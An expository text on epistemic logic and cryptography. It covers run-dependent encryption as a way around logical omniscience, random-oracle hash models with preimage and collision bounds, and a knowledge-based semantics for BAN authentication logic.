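Suppose there are two messages and one key, and Bob does not have the key. Two runs give the messages opposite encryptions.

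| Run | String for {attack}ₖ | String for {retreat}ₖ | Alice encrypts | Bob receives at time 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0110 | 1011 | attack | 0110 |
| r₂ | 1011 | 0110 | retreat | 0110 |

Bob's local state at time 1 contains a clock reading and the string 0110. This state is the same in both runs, so in either run he considers both possible. The definition of K then gives the following results.

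| Statement at time 1 | In r₁ | In r₂ | Does Bob know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob has received 0110 | true | true | yes |
| 0110 encrypts either "attack" or "retreat" | true | true | yes |
| 0110 encrypts "attack" | true | false | no |

These are the answers we want. Bob also does not know which message Alice encrypted, since she chose "attack" in r₁ and "retreat" in r₂. He knows that he does not know which one it was, by negative introspection.

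The order of K and the quantifier matters here. Every run assigns some string to {attack}ₖ, so Bob knows that there is such a string:

K_B ∃x ([{attack}ₖ] = x)

But there is no particular string that he knows to be the encryption of "attack", because it is 0110 in one run and 1011 in the other. The following formula is therefore false:

∃x K_B ([{attack}ₖ] = x)

The first formula means that Bob knows "attack" has an encryption, and the second means that he knows what the encryption is. When the cipher has the same values in every run, both formulas are true, and the model cannot represent the difference between knowing that a function has a value and knowing the value.

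In the two-run system, Bob receives 0110 in both runs, so, oddly, he knows at time 0 that he will receive it. Adding two more runs removes this advance knowledge. In r₃ the cipher is the same as in r₁, but Alice encrypts "retreat" and Bob receives 1011. In r₄ the cipher is the same as in r₂, but Alice encrypts "attack" and Bob again receives 1011. The four runs cover every combination of cipher and message. Bob no longer knows in advance which string will arrive, and when it does, he still cannot tell what it encrypts.

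For Bob to remain ignorant, the system must include a run in which a different cipher and a different message produce the same string he receives. Varying the cipher alone is not enough. Suppose Alice always encrypts "attack", so that only r₁ and r₄ remain. The cipher still differs between the two runs, but when Bob receives 0110 he can rule out r₄, where he would have received 1011, so he knows that 0110 encrypts "attack". This is reasonable, because he already knew the message and could learn one entry in the codebook from the string. An eavesdropper who already knows a message can learn its encryption in the same way.

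Bob's knowledge that 0110 encrypts one of the two messages also depends on which runs the system includes. Halpern and colleagues allow an agent to receive a string that does not represent any term. Suppose we add a run r₅ in which {attack}ₖ is 1011, {retreat}ₖ is 1100, and an intruder sends Bob 0110, which represents no term. Bob has the same local state at time 1 in r₁ and r₅, so he no longer knows that the string encrypts anything. If the modeler wants him to know this, the system must exclude such intruders, or the message must arrive with something an intruder could not produce.

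### What a key adds

Alice uses the key k in all of these runs, and keys represent themselves, so by necessitation Bob knows which key she uses. He still cannot interpret 0110, because knowing which symbols make up a key is different from knowing what the cipher does with them. A larger system would include runs with other keys, and Bob would then not know which key she uses either.

Suppose Carol, the intended recipient, has the key k, and that at time 1 her local state contains only k, a clock reading and the string 0110. Her local state is then the same in r₁ and r₂, so she does not know what the string encrypts either. For her to know, the modeler must let her use the key and record the result in her local state. If she decrypts 0110, she gets "attack" in r₁ and "retreat" in r₂. Her local states in the two runs then differ, so she knows the message. The logic has a formula, extractᵢ(m),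 for agent i's extracting the message m from what it has received.

Alice is in a similar position before she encrypts anything. In the four-run system, suppose she has chosen "attack" at time 0 but has not yet applied the cipher. She considers both r₁ and r₄ possible, so she doesn't know whether the result will be 0110 or 1011 until she encrypts the message and sees the string. People likewise don't usually know a function's value until they have worked it out, even if they are able to do so. Under the standard models with a fixed cipher, Alice knows the encryption of every message before she starts.

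### Where the derivation of omniscience stops

Logical omniscience follows from necessitation and closure under known implication. Both still hold in this construction, but necessitation applies to fewer statements.

With a fixed cipher, "0110 represents {attack}ₖ" is true at all points, so Bob knows it by necessitation. Once the system includes r₂, the statement is true in r₁ and false in r₂. It is therefore no longer valid in the system, and necessitation, though still sound, does not apply to it.

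Several weaker statements about the cipher are still valid, including these:

- {attack}ₖ has a string.
- {attack}ₖ and {retreat}ₖ have different strings.
- The plaintext "attack" represents itself.

Bob knows all of these and everything that follows from them. None of them, alone or together, implies that {attack}ₖ is 0110.

Closure under known implication still holds, but it is now harmless. Suppose Bob learns that 0110 represents {attack}ₖ. He also knows that encryption is unique, so he knows that 0110 does not represent {retreat}ₖ. The S5 axioms hold too, because two points are still indistinguishable to an agent exactly when its local state is the same at both. The modeler can therefore use all the usual rules for reasoning about K, including when reasoning about what one agent knows about another's knowledge.

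The construction uses the difference between validity in a system and mathematical truth. The statement that Alice uses k is valid in this system, but it is not a mathematical truth. If the modeler lets a mathematical function vary, a mathematical truth can also fail to be valid. For example, if the real cipher turns "attack" and k into 0110, that is a mathematical truth, but it is not valid in a system that contains r₂.

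According to the abstract of the 2017 paper, the knowledge operator still allows for unlimited computation. Bob could list every encoding that satisfies the constraints and work out what each implies about 0110. He would still have at least two candidates, because nothing in his local state favors one over another. Like the generals in the coordinated attack problem, he lacks information that no calculation can supply. The generals' missing information concerns an event, the arrival of a messenger, while Bob's concerns a function whose values are mathematical facts outside the model.

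### What makes the added runs impossible

Suppose Alice uses a real, published cipher that turns "attack" and k into 0110. The run r₂, in which the result is 1011, could then never happen. Halpern and colleagues call such runs "impossible". r₂ is impossible only because its function differs from the one the cipher's designers defined, not because of anything about Alice, Bob or the network.

Impossible runs follow logic much more closely than the impossible worlds that Hintikka and Rantala introduced. *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge* (2023) explains that a model with no constraints on impossible worlds includes worlds where "φ and ψ" is true although neither φ nor ψ is. In r₂, by contrast, the laws of logic hold, so a conjunction is true exactly when both halves are, and no statement is true together with its negation. All the facts of arithmetic that do not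 involve the cipher also hold in r₂.

Unlike impossible worlds, impossible runs therefore cannot represent someone who knows two facts but has not drawn the conclusion that follows from them. In exchange, the modeler does not have to decide which laws of logic may fail. Bob remains a perfect logician, and the construction ensures that the facts he should not know don't follow from the facts he knows.

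Ordinary epistemic logics already use functions whose values differ between worlds. In "Sam's employer is Acme", for example, the employer can be one company in one world and another in the next. The logic that Chen, Saffidine and Schwering (2018) study in *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* also lets each world assign values to function terms, but it avoids omniscience by limiting the depth of an agent's reasoning with a number called the belief level. Reasoning is tractable for any constant level, but it is PSPACE-complete when the level is part of the input, which makes it harder than classical reasoning if PSPACE is larger than NP. The 2017 construction sets no such limit. Unusually, it lets values differ between worlds for a function whose true values are mathematically necessary.

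Bob usually knows which cipher Alice is using, since the specifications of modern ciphers are public and security is supposed to depend only on the key. But the model cannot include this knowledge in full. If a complete specification were true in every run, only one encryption function would satisfy it. The impossible runs would disappear, and Bob would again know what 0110 encrypts. The model therefore represents someone who cannot exploit the specification as if they did not have it. This gives the right answers about what Bob can read, but it does not literally describe the information he has.

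### Use beyond security

Halpern and colleagues suggest their approach should be useful beyond security. In principle, a modeler in another field can find the function that is hard to compute, let it vary between runs, and keep constant whatever the agents ought to know about it. The primality model from *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, in which the label "prime" varies between worlds, can be read as an example, although Halpern and Pucella did not present it that way.

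The last step of the method is easier for ciphers than for most of mathematics. Multiplication illustrates the problem. Suppose a modeler wants to describe an agent who cannot factor large numbers, and so lets products vary between runs. The agent ought to know the two rules that define multiplication on the whole numbers:

x × 0 = 0

x × (y + 1) = (x × y) + x

If both rules hold for all numbers in every run, and addition is the same in every run, the rules determine every product. The first rule gives x × 0, and the second then gives x × 1, x × 2, and so on. The agent therefore knows every product and can factor any number. To prevent this, the modeler must let one of the rules fail for some numbers, and the agent then no longer knows a rule that schoolchildren learn. A cipher is different because its designers try to make its output look patternless to anyone without the key, so a short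 list of constraints can include most of what an outsider could use.

Later researchers appear to have made little use of the suggestion. The closest successor is Leuștean and Macovei's logic in *DELP*, which deals only with security and is implemented in Lean, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Leuștean and Macovei cite the 2017 language as one of their three main starting points and restate it in full, including its strings and the formula [m] = s. But their own logic has only message terms and no strings. Its formula @m means that the message m belongs to the information collected during the protocol, and by one of its axioms, an agent who sends or receives m knows @m.

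If Bob receives "attack" encrypted with k, then in this logic he knows @{attack}ₖ. Without k, the rules for taking messages apart do not let him derive "attack" from {attack}ₖ. However, the statement he knows already contains the plaintext. If Alice had encrypted "retreat", he would have known @{retreat}ₖ instead. The logic has no formula for what Bob observes, which is a string that could be either. Leuștean and Macovei plan to add trust, time and, following the 2017 paper, probability to their system, but they do not mention adding strings.

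## How does an agent learn a random function by querying it?

If Bob's ignorance of a cipher is a lack of information, he should be able to reduce it by using the cipher. Halpern and colleagues point out that cryptographers already have models in which encryption is a randomly chosen function that agents do not know at first and learn about by calling it on particular inputs. Halpern and colleagues remark that a suitable interpreted system can capture such models, but they do not construct one. The system described here is one way to do so, based on the definitions in their paper. The added details and worked examples are not theirs.

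The examples use a hash function instead of a cipher, because a hash function needs no key. It turns an input, such as a password or a document, into a short string of fixed length. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) describes the usual idealization, the random oracle model. In this model, all parties, including the adversary, can query the same function, which is equally likely to be any of the possible functions.

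### Recording the queries

Consider functions from a finite set of inputs to strings of k bits (from here on, k is a length and not a key). A random function is drawn from all such functions with equal probability. Bellare and Rogaway, in their course chapter *Pseudorandom Functions*, count 65,536 functions from just 3-bit inputs to 2-bit outputs. They also warn that "random" describes how the function was chosen, not what it looks like, so the function that returns 00 for every input is as likely as any other.

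The system then has four features:

- In each run, the environment's initial state contains the complete table of a function H, which stays the same for the whole run.
- In any round, an agent may query H at an input x. The pair (x, H(x)) then enters that agent's local state and nobody else's.
- For every possible function, the system contains runs in which H is that function.
- The choice of H is uniform and independent of all other random events in the run.

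In *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol* (Halpern and Pass, 2017), an agent's local state lists the messages it has sent and received in each round and the outcomes of its coin tosses. A query to H can be recorded there as another kind of event. The answer resembles the outcome of a coin toss, except that everyone who asks the same question gets the same answer. A modeler could instead treat H as another agent, which the others query by message, but an adversary in these systems can monitor and control all messages, so it could read every query and change every answer.

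The standard definition of knowledge now gives sensible results. If Bob queries x and receives y, his local state contains the pair (x, y), as it does at every point he cannot distinguish from this one. The record is accurate in every run, so he knows that H(x) = y. If he has not queried x, he does not know H(x), because there are other runs in which he has seen exactly the same things but H differs only at x. More generally, if Bob's only information about H comes from his own queries, he considers possible exactly those functions that agree with all the answers he has recorded. He never loses an answer, because events are only added to his local state.

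Recording an agent's queries gives a more detailed account of its knowledge than one the 2017 paper uses for ciphers, because the agent learns values one at a time. When Halpern and colleagues analyze an older logic of authentication, they assume that an agent with a key knows the encryption, under that key, of every string it can generate, even before it has encrypted anything.

### Probability at a point

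Halpern and colleagues assign probabilities to runs, but what Bob considers likely changes during a run, so he needs a probability at each point. The rule is to take the runs that he still considers possible and rescale their probabilities so that they add up to 1. If μ is the probability distribution on runs, then Bob's probability for φ at time t is

Pr(φ) = μ(runs he considers possible in which φ is true at t) / μ(runs he considers possible)

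This is ordinary conditional probability, given Bob's local state. It is easy to apply because his local state shows how many rounds have passed, so each run he considers possible contributes exactly one point. If he could lose track of time, a single run might contain several points he could not tell apart, and the modeler would have to decide how to divide the run's probability among them.

Some events in a run, such as an adversary's choice of one method of attack over another, have no obvious probability. Halpern and colleagues therefore first divide the runs into cells, an approach that Halpern and Tuttle (1993) discuss in *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries*. Runs in the same cell share all such choices and differ only in their random events. Each cell has its own distribution μ, and the rule above uses only the runs in the same cell as the actual run.

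Suppose that H has one-bit outputs and that Eve, an adversary, sends Bob the message "H(a) = 1". Bob knows that Eve either queries H(a) and reports the answer, or sends this message without querying. If she reports the answer, Bob receives the message only when it is true, so his probability that H(a) = 1 is 1. If she doesn't query, he receives the message whatever H(a) is, so his probability is 1/2. He cannot tell which strategy Eve used, so he knows only that the probability is at least 1/2.

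To give Bob a single number, the modeler would have to specify how likely Eve is to use each strategy. If both were equally likely, the number would be 2/3. But a security guarantee based on a guess about the attacker's habits would not be very useful.

A cell has to specify Eve's whole strategy, including what she would ask after each possible answer, not just the queries she actually makes. Suppose she queries a first, then b if the answer is 0 and c if it is 1. If a cell contained only the runs in which she queries a and then b, every H in it would have H(a) = 0, so H would no longer be uniformly distributed within the cell.

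### Choosing the function early or late

In this system, the whole of H exists before anyone queries it. For calculations, it is often easier to choose each value only when someone first asks for it. Bellare and Rogaway describe this as a program with a table that starts empty. When the program receives a new input, it picks a random output, stores it in the table and returns it. If it receives the same input again, it returns the stored output.

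Both procedures produce the same answers with the same probabilities. Let there be N inputs, and consider any q different inputs and any list of q answers. There are 2^(kN) functions in total. Of these, 2^(k(N − q)) give the listed answers, because the values at the other N − q inputs can be anything. If all of H is chosen in advance, the probability of the answers is therefore

2^(k(N − q)) / 2^(kN) = 2^(−kq)

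If the program chooses values on demand, each answer has probability 2^(−k), independently of the others, so q answers again have probability 2^(−kq). This holds even if the agent picks later inputs in response to earlier answers, because the value at a new input is still uniform under both procedures.

*A Direct Lazy Sampling Proof Technique in Probabilistic Relational Hoare Logic* (2023) credits the same two cryptographers with formally introducing a way to reason about lazy sampling, in which a program chooses values on demand, by relating such programs to ones that choose all the values in advance. Formal proofs for realistic programming languages are harder than the counting argument, because a program that uses the hash function may also store functions and change its own memory. In *Asynchronous Probabilistic Couplings in Higher-Order Separation Logic*, Gregersen, Aguirre and colleagues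 (2023) gave a computer-checked proof for such a language that no program can distinguish a hash function chosen in advance from one chosen on demand.

Their proof gives each input an imaginary tape that holds the value the on-demand version will return if queried on that input. The choice of which tape to read cannot depend on what the tapes contain. Gregersen and colleagues show that without this restriction, one could "prove" that a single fair coin toss is equivalent to a program that tosses two coins and reports whether at least one came up heads, even though the single toss gives heads half the time and the program reports "yes" three quarters of the time.

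Choosing H in advance is better for a model of knowledge, because "H(c) = 1" is then true or false at every point, even if nobody ever queries c, so the model can represent Bob not knowing whether it is true. Choosing values on demand is better for calculating probabilities, because it makes clear that earlier answers contain no information about the value at a new input.

The two versions are equivalent only for agents who learn about H by querying it. Suppose someone who has seen the complete table of a one-bit H tells Bob that an odd number of inputs have the value 1. Once Bob has queried all but one of the inputs, he can work out the last value. A program that tossed a new coin for this value would have a 50% chance of contradicting what Bob was told.

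### Eight functions

The smallest interesting case has three inputs, a, b and c, and one-bit outputs. There are eight possible functions, each with probability 1/8. We write them as 000, 001, 010 and so on up to 111, so 101 is the function with H(a) = 1, H(b) = 0 and H(c) = 1. Suppose that H is 101 and that Bob queries a, b and c in that order.

| Bob's recorded answers | Functions left | Pr(H(c) = 1) | Pr(at least two values are 1) | Pr(all three values are equal) |
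|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| H(a) = 1 | 4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| H(a) = 1, H(b) = 0 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| H(a) = 1, H(b) = 0, H(c) = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every query halves the number of functions that are still possible. After the first, Bob knows that H(a) = 1, and the functions 100, 101, 110 and 111 remain. He has learned nothing about H(c), which still has probability 1/2 of being 1 until he queries c.

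His opinions about the function as a whole do change. At least two of the three values are in fact 1. His probability for this rises to 3/4 after the first query and falls back to 1/2 after the second, so a correct answer has made him less confident of something true. After two queries he also knows that the three values are not all equal, although he doesn't yet know which function H is.

Before Bob asks anything, he knows that at least two of H's three inputs have the same value, because there are only two possible outputs. But each pair has only probability 1/2 of having the same value. As with the encryption of "attack", he knows that such a pair exists without being able to identify one.

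Other agents can learn about what Bob knows. Suppose Carol sees Bob query a but does not see the answer. She knows that he now knows H(a), although her probability that H(a) = 1 is still 1/2. If she then queries a and receives 1, she knows that he received 1 too, because they both queried the same function.

In this example, Bob knows a statement about H exactly when he assigns it probability 1, because there is only one cell and every function in it has positive probability. With infinitely many inputs, he can assign probability 1 to a statement without knowing it. The probability that H is 0 at every input is then zero, but there is still a run in which this happens. So if Bob has seen only zeros so far, he assigns probability 1 to the statement that H is 1 somewhere, but he does not know it.

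### A password that matches its hash

Websites often store the hash of a password instead of the password, and anyone who obtains the hash can use it to test guesses. Suppose a secret password is one of four equally likely candidates, and its hash is public. The hash function H has 8-bit outputs, so there are 256 possible hashes. Bob hashes the first candidate and gets the public hash.

If the first candidate is the secret, it was certain to match. If the secret is one of the other three, the first candidate had only a 1 in 256 chance of matching. Bob's probability that the first candidate is the secret is therefore

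(1/4 × 1) / (1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/256) = 256/259 ≈ 0.988

This is strong evidence, but Bob does not know that he has found the secret. In some of the runs he considers possible, the secret is the second candidate and the first happens to have the same hash. Each of the other three candidates still has probability 1/259.

A longer hash of 256 bits lowers the probability that Bob is wrong to about 3 × 10⁻⁷⁷, but he still does not know the secret in the strict sense. Halpern and colleagues describe such cases with an operator K^α, where K^α φ means that the agent knows φ has probability at least 1 − α. After the 8-bit hash matches, Bob knows the secret in this weaker sense, with α = 0.012.

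A mismatch is more conclusive than a match, because a candidate whose hash differs from the public one cannot be the secret. Bob can therefore become certain of the secret by eliminating the other candidates. Suppose the first candidate matches and he tests the rest. If the second doesn't match, his probability that the first is the secret rises to 0.992. If the third doesn't match either, it rises to 0.996, and if the fourth also fails, he knows that the first is the secret. But if the second had matched too, the first two would then be equally likely, with a probability of about 0.498 each.

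These figures assume that the password was chosen at random. If the modeler instead treats it as the user's free choice, there are four cells, one for each password. The probability that the first candidate is the password is 1 in the first cell and 0 in the other three. After the match Bob still considers all four cells possible, so he knows only that the probability is at least 0. This is too pessimistic, because a match would be a rare coincidence in three of the four cells. The modeler has to give the password a probability distribution to represent what a guess reveals. Halpern and colleagues do this for nonces, using the distribution to represent how hard a nonce is to guess.

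The result also changes if H is injective in every run, so that different inputs always have different outputs. No other candidate can then have the same hash as the first, so after the match Bob knows that the first candidate is the secret. If H were injective only in the actual run, Bob would not know this, because he would still consider functions that are not injective possible. Even without the requirement, about 97.7 percent of random functions give the four candidates four different hashes. Bob gains certainty because the requirement excludes the other 2.3 percent.

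We can also choose an injective function on demand, by picking each new answer from the outputs that have not yet appeared. Bellare and Rogaway use this method for random permutations, which are injective functions from a set to itself. The answers are no longer independent. For example, if the set has three elements, Bob knows the third value after querying the other two.

The 2017 paper's requirement that encryption be unique has the same effect as injectivity. If an eavesdropper encrypts a guessed message under a guessed key and gets the string Alice sent, the eavesdropper knows what that string encrypts. With a hash function, the eavesdropper generally can't be certain, because hash functions turn long inputs into short outputs, so some inputs must share a hash.

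### Finding preimages and collisions

An input with a given hash is called a preimage of that hash. Suppose an adversary wants a preimage of a k-bit string that was fixed before anyone queried H. When the adversary queries a new input, the answer is equally likely to be any of the 2ᵏ outputs, so it is the target with probability 1/2ᵏ. The probability of success within q queries cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities for the individual queries, so it is at most

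q / 2ᵏ

A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same hash. The second query has one earlier answer to match, the third has at most two, and so on. The probability of a collision within q queries is therefore at most

(1 + 2 + … + (q − 1)) / 2ᵏ = q(q − 1) / 2ᵏ⁺¹

which is slightly less than q²/2ᵏ⁺¹. Bellare and Rogaway use this sum to bound how well an adversary can distinguish a random function from a random permutation. They also give a lower bound of 0.3 × q(q − 1)/2ᵏ, which applies as long as q is at least 2 and no more than about 1.4 times the square root of 2ᵏ. In that range, the upper bound is less than twice the true value.

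Collisions are much easier to find than preimages because any two queried inputs can collide, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of queries.

| Hash length | Queries | Preimage, at most | Collision, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 20 | 0.078 | 0.74 |
| 256 bits | 3 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁹ | 4 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 256 bits | 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) | 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | 0.5 |

The second row is roughly the number of queries an adversary could make in a billion years at a trillion queries per second. For the 8-bit hash, the exact probabilities are about 0.075 for a preimage and 0.53 for a collision.

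These bounds hold however much the adversary computes between queries, because it lacks only the values of H it has not asked for. If there are more than 2ᵏ inputs, it knows from the start that collisions exist, but it does not know of any particular one. The bounds also hold for every strategy, and therefore in every cell, so every agent knows at the start that the adversary's chance of success is at most the bound, without knowing anything about the adversary's strategy.

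The preimage bound does not apply to the password example, because there the target is the hash of one of four candidates and was not fixed independently of H. With an 8-bit hash, q/2ᵏ is only 0.4 percent for a single query, but Bob's first guess has a 25.3 percent chance of matching. If the secret is equally likely to be any of M candidates, the probability of finding a match within q queries is at most

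q/M + q/2ᵏ

A longer hash reduces only the second term. If a password comes from a list of a million, an adversary who has its hash can find a match in at most a million queries, even if the hash has 256 bits.

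## What does the construction show about security protocols, and how do its rivals compare?

Authentication protocols let parties on a network check whom they are talking to and agree on secret keys. In *A Logic of Authentication* (1990), Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Roger Needham introduced BAN logic, named after their initials, which analyzes these protocols by tracking what each party comes to believe as messages arrive. They gave rules for deriving new beliefs from old ones, but no models of a running protocol to determine whether the resulting statements are true. Halpern and colleagues use run-dependent encryption to supply such models.

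### Rules without models

BAN logic has a small vocabulary. An agent can believe a statement, see a message, have said a message, or control a statement, which means having authority over whether it is true. A message is fresh if it does not date from an earlier session. A key is good for two agents if they can use it to communicate securely.

Pucella (2013), in *Knowledge and Security*, works through a small example. Bob sends Alice a nonce n, and she replies with a secret value m and the nonce, both encrypted with their shared key k. The analyst first has to "idealize" the protocol by replacing each message with a formula that expresses its intent. Alice's reply becomes the statement "m is a secret between Alice and Bob", together with n, encrypted with k. The rules then give Bob the following beliefs:

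1. He believes that k is a good key, and he did not send the reply himself, so he believes that Alice said it.
2. He believes that n is fresh, so he believes that the whole reply is fresh.
3. Agents say only what they believe, so he believes that Alice believes m is secret.
4. If he also believes that Alice controls whether m is secret, he believes it himself.

If a protocol has a flaw, the analyst usually finds that some desired belief cannot be derived. The logic is attractive because its steps follow the informal arguments that protocol designers give. But idealization happens outside the logic, and Pucella calls it somewhat subjective.

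The lack of models is a more serious problem. In *Dynamic epistemic verification of security protocols*, Dechesne and Wang point out that this lack left the value of BAN proofs unclear, and that other methods found attacks on protocols that analysts had already proved correct. The best-known of these attacks is Gavin Lowe's on the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol, in which two parties identify themselves by decrypting each other's nonces. Suppose Alice opens a session with Isabel, a registered but dishonest user. Isabel re-encrypts Alice's nonce for Bob and poses as Alice. Bob answers with Alice's nonce and his own, encrypted for Alice. Isabel cannot read the answer, but she forwards it to Alice, who takes it for Isabel's reply, decrypts it and returns Bob's nonce to her. Isabel sends the nonce to Bob, who concludes that he is talking to Alice. Lowe repaired the protocol by having Bob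 include his name in his answer. Without models, it is hard to say which assumption of the earlier proof this attack violates.

Logical omniscience made it hard to find good models of BAN logic. *Logical Omniscience in the Semantics of BAN Logic* (Cohen and Dam, 2005) gives a simple example. A message that contains something fresh is itself fresh, so "n is fresh" entails "{n}ₖ is fresh". An omniscient agent who knows the first statement therefore knows the second. In BAN logic, an agent should reach this conclusion only if it has k, because otherwise it cannot tell that the ciphertext contains n. Omniscience also prevented a completeness proof, according to Cohen and Dam's *A Completeness Result for BAN Logic*. Agents in the usual models know more than BAN's rules let them derive, so some statements that are true in those models have no proof.

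### Belief as a kind of knowledge

Halpern and colleagues translate each expression in BAN's vocabulary into a formula about knowledge, time and probability, rather than giving the vocabulary new models.

| BAN expression | Translation |
|---|---|
| Agent i believes F | i knows with probability 1 that F is true if the run is good, and does not dismiss a good run as having probability 0 |
| i sees m | i knows that it can extract m |
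| i said m | at some earlier time, i sent a string that it knew to contain the string representing m |
| i controls F | i is certain of F, assuming a good run, exactly when F is true |
| m is fresh | nobody sent a string containing m, except possibly in the last l steps |
| k is good for i and j | i and j can extract k, and nobody else can |

In symbols, the translation of "i believes F" is

¬Kᵢ⁰¬good ∧ Kᵢ⁰(good → F)

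where K⁰φ means that the agent knows φ has probability 1. Good runs are those in which no unlikely mishap occurs, such as an adversary guessing a nonce. The modeler chooses them and would normally give them a high probability. The first half of the formula is necessary because an agent who was certain that the run was bad would otherwise believe everything. Unlike knowledge, belief in this sense can be false. If an adversary does guess the nonce, Bob can go on believing that it is secret.

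The translation uses only "probability 1" and "probability above 0", and Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary belief operator would have been enough. They used probability because a more general version, in which believing means knowing with some chosen probability, is also sound.

The translation separates freshness from unpredictability, which researchers often conflate. A nonce is fresh if nobody has used it before, and unpredictable if an adversary is unlikely to guess it. A sequence number, for example, is fresh but easy to predict. In the translation, "fresh" covers only the first property, and a probability distribution over nonces represents the second.

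"Good key" is a poor basic concept because its definition has to change with the protocol. In many protocols, for example, a server creates the key, so a third party has it too. Halpern and colleagues decided against requiring the two users to have common knowledge that their key is good, because users on an unreliable network, like the two generals, could never attain it. Two people can sensibly start using a new key without such common knowledge.

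### What an agent can generate

To apply the translation, the modeler has to say which messages an agent can extract. Halpern and colleagues define this using the set of strings that the agent can generate at a given point. It is the smallest set that meets four conditions:

1. It contains every string the agent has received or started with, all agents' names and all formulas.
2. It contains a pair exactly when it contains both parts.
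3. If it contains the string for {s}ₖ and the key that decrypts it, it contains s.
4. If it contains s and k, it contains the string for {s}ₖ.

Suppose that 0110 represents {attack}ₖ, where "attack" is a plaintext, and that Bob and Carol both receive it. Carol has k, so she can generate "attack" by the third condition. Bob does not have k, and nothing else puts "attack" in his set. Both have the abilities of a Dolev–Yao agent, which can take apart and assemble messages with the keys it has but cannot break a cipher.

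The conditions describe which strings an agent can produce, not what it knows about them. In the earlier system with runs r₁ and r₂, Carol could hold both k and 0110 without knowing what 0110 encrypts, because her local state was the same in both runs. Halpern and colleagues exclude such cases with two assumptions about any runs r and r′ that the agent cannot tell apart at the points in question:

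- (a) If the agent can generate the string for {s}ₖ in r and the key that decrypts it, then {s}ₖ has the same string in r′.
- (b) If the agent can generate s and k, then {s}ₖ has the same string in r′.

Having a key therefore means knowing the relevant values of the encryption function. The assumptions also ensure that an agent can generate the same strings at any two points where it has the same local state.

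They restrict which runs a system can contain. The runs r₁ and r₂ give "attack" and "retreat" opposite encryptions under the same key, so they cannot both belong to a system in which Carol holds that key and receives 0110 in each. Bob's ignorance must then have another source, such as a run with a different key. Alice and Carol might share k in one run, where 0110 is {attack}ₖ, and k′ in another, where 0110 is {retreat}ₖ′. Carol can tell these runs apart by looking at her key, but Bob cannot. This example is not in the 2017 paper, but it fits the principle that a cipher's security should depend on the key.

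The paper does not mention a stranger consequence of public keys. Every agent starts with all the public keys and can generate every formula. By assumption (b), Bob therefore knows how each formula encrypts under Alice's public key. If he intercepts one of these encryptions, he knows which formula it contains without testing any guesses. For a cipher that always encrypts a message the same way, this is reasonable when there are few candidates to test, but not when there are too many to try. Adding a nonce that Bob cannot generate prevents him from identifying the formula.

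### When the rules are sound

With these definitions, Halpern and colleagues prove that the translated BAN rules are valid, given some conditions that BAN logic leaves implicit. For every rule, the agents must be Dolev–Yao agents with no prior information except all the public keys, their own private keys, the nonces the protocol gives them and a finite number of guesses.

Two rules need further assumptions. The first BAN rule, which lets Bob infer from a good key and an encrypted message that Alice said it, requires that Bob never put another agent's name in the sender field of an encrypted message. The rule that lets him infer "Alice believes it" from "Alice said it recently" requires Alice to be honest, meaning that she forges no sender fields and says only what she believes will still be true when the message arrives. This rule also requires that in a good run, agents always assign positive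 probability to the run being good.

The main benefit is that an analyst can now check these conditions against a particular protocol. Earlier accounts built some of them into the definitions of terms. In the best-known attempt to give BAN logic a semantics (1991), Abadi and Mark Tuttle made Dolev–Yao abilities part of what "said" and "sees" mean. Halpern and colleagues put these abilities in the extraction rule instead, so a modeler can replace them with those of a stronger or weaker adversary. They also make idealization unnecessary, since the runs come from the protocol itself.

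But soundness alone is weak evidence for a translation. Halpern and colleagues note that translating every BAN formula as "true" would also make all the rules valid. The case for their translation depends on whether its definitions match what protocol designers mean.

### A sealed message inside another

The definition of "said" is the hardest to get right. Suppose Bob receives the word "attack" unencrypted, and later receives "attack" encrypted with a key he does not have. If he forwards the encrypted string, he has not said "attack", because he cannot tell that the string contains it.

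Halpern and colleagues use nested encryption to show that the definition must also specify exactly what Bob knows. In a slightly adapted version of their example, Alice gives Bob the string 1100, which is "attack" encrypted with k′, a key that she shares with Carol but not with him. Bob encrypts 1100 again, with a key k that he shares with Carol, and sends her the result, s. Has Bob said {attack}ₖ′? There are two ways to define the question, where x ⊑ s means that s can be built from x by pairing and encryption:

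∃x ([{attack}ₖ′] = x ∧ K_B(x ⊑ s))

K_B ∃x ([{attack}ₖ′] = x ∧ x ⊑ s)

The first formula is true because the string 1100 represents {attack}ₖ′ and Bob knows that 1100 is part of what he sent, since he put it there. He does not need to know what the string represents. The second formula requires him to know that s contains an encryption of "attack" under k′. It is false because Bob considers a run possible in which {attack}ₖ′ is some other string and does not occur in s.

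The first BAN rule is sound only on the first reading. Carol has both keys, so she can remove the outer layer and recognize 1100 as {attack}ₖ′. She believes that k is good for her and Bob, and by the rule she concludes that Bob said {attack}ₖ′. Her conclusion is correct on the first reading, since Bob must have had 1100 to encrypt it. On the second reading, the rule leads her from true premises to a false conclusion.

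Abadi and Tuttle's version fails on such examples. They claimed that their semantics made the rule sound, but Paul Syverson and Paul van Oorschot found that it did not. In Abadi and Tuttle's semantics, a blank token replaces every message that an agent cannot decrypt in the agent's view of its own local state. Bob therefore cannot tell 1100 from any other ciphertext he cannot decrypt, and he does not even know that he sent it. Cohen and Dam trace the failure of several earlier semantics to this feature, which keeps agents from knowing which messages they have received. With strings, Bob always knows that he received 1100, whatever it represents.

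Halpern and colleagues do not insist that their reading is what "said" means, and they suspect that Burrows and his colleagues had not noticed the difference. In everyday speech, someone who passes on a sealed letter has not said what is in it. The first reading partly fits this usage, because on that reading Bob has said the ciphertext {attack}ₖ′ but not the word "attack".

### The same puzzle in other models

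Several other approaches also leave Bob ignorant of what 0110 encrypts, but for different reasons.

| Approach | Why Bob cannot read 0110 |
|---|---|
| Run-dependent encryption | in another possible run, 0110 encrypts something else |
| Blank tokens | every string that he cannot decrypt looks the same to him |
| Renamed messages | {attack}ₖ may correspond to {retreat}ₖ at another point |
| Virtual agents | he cannot use the agent that does the decrypting |
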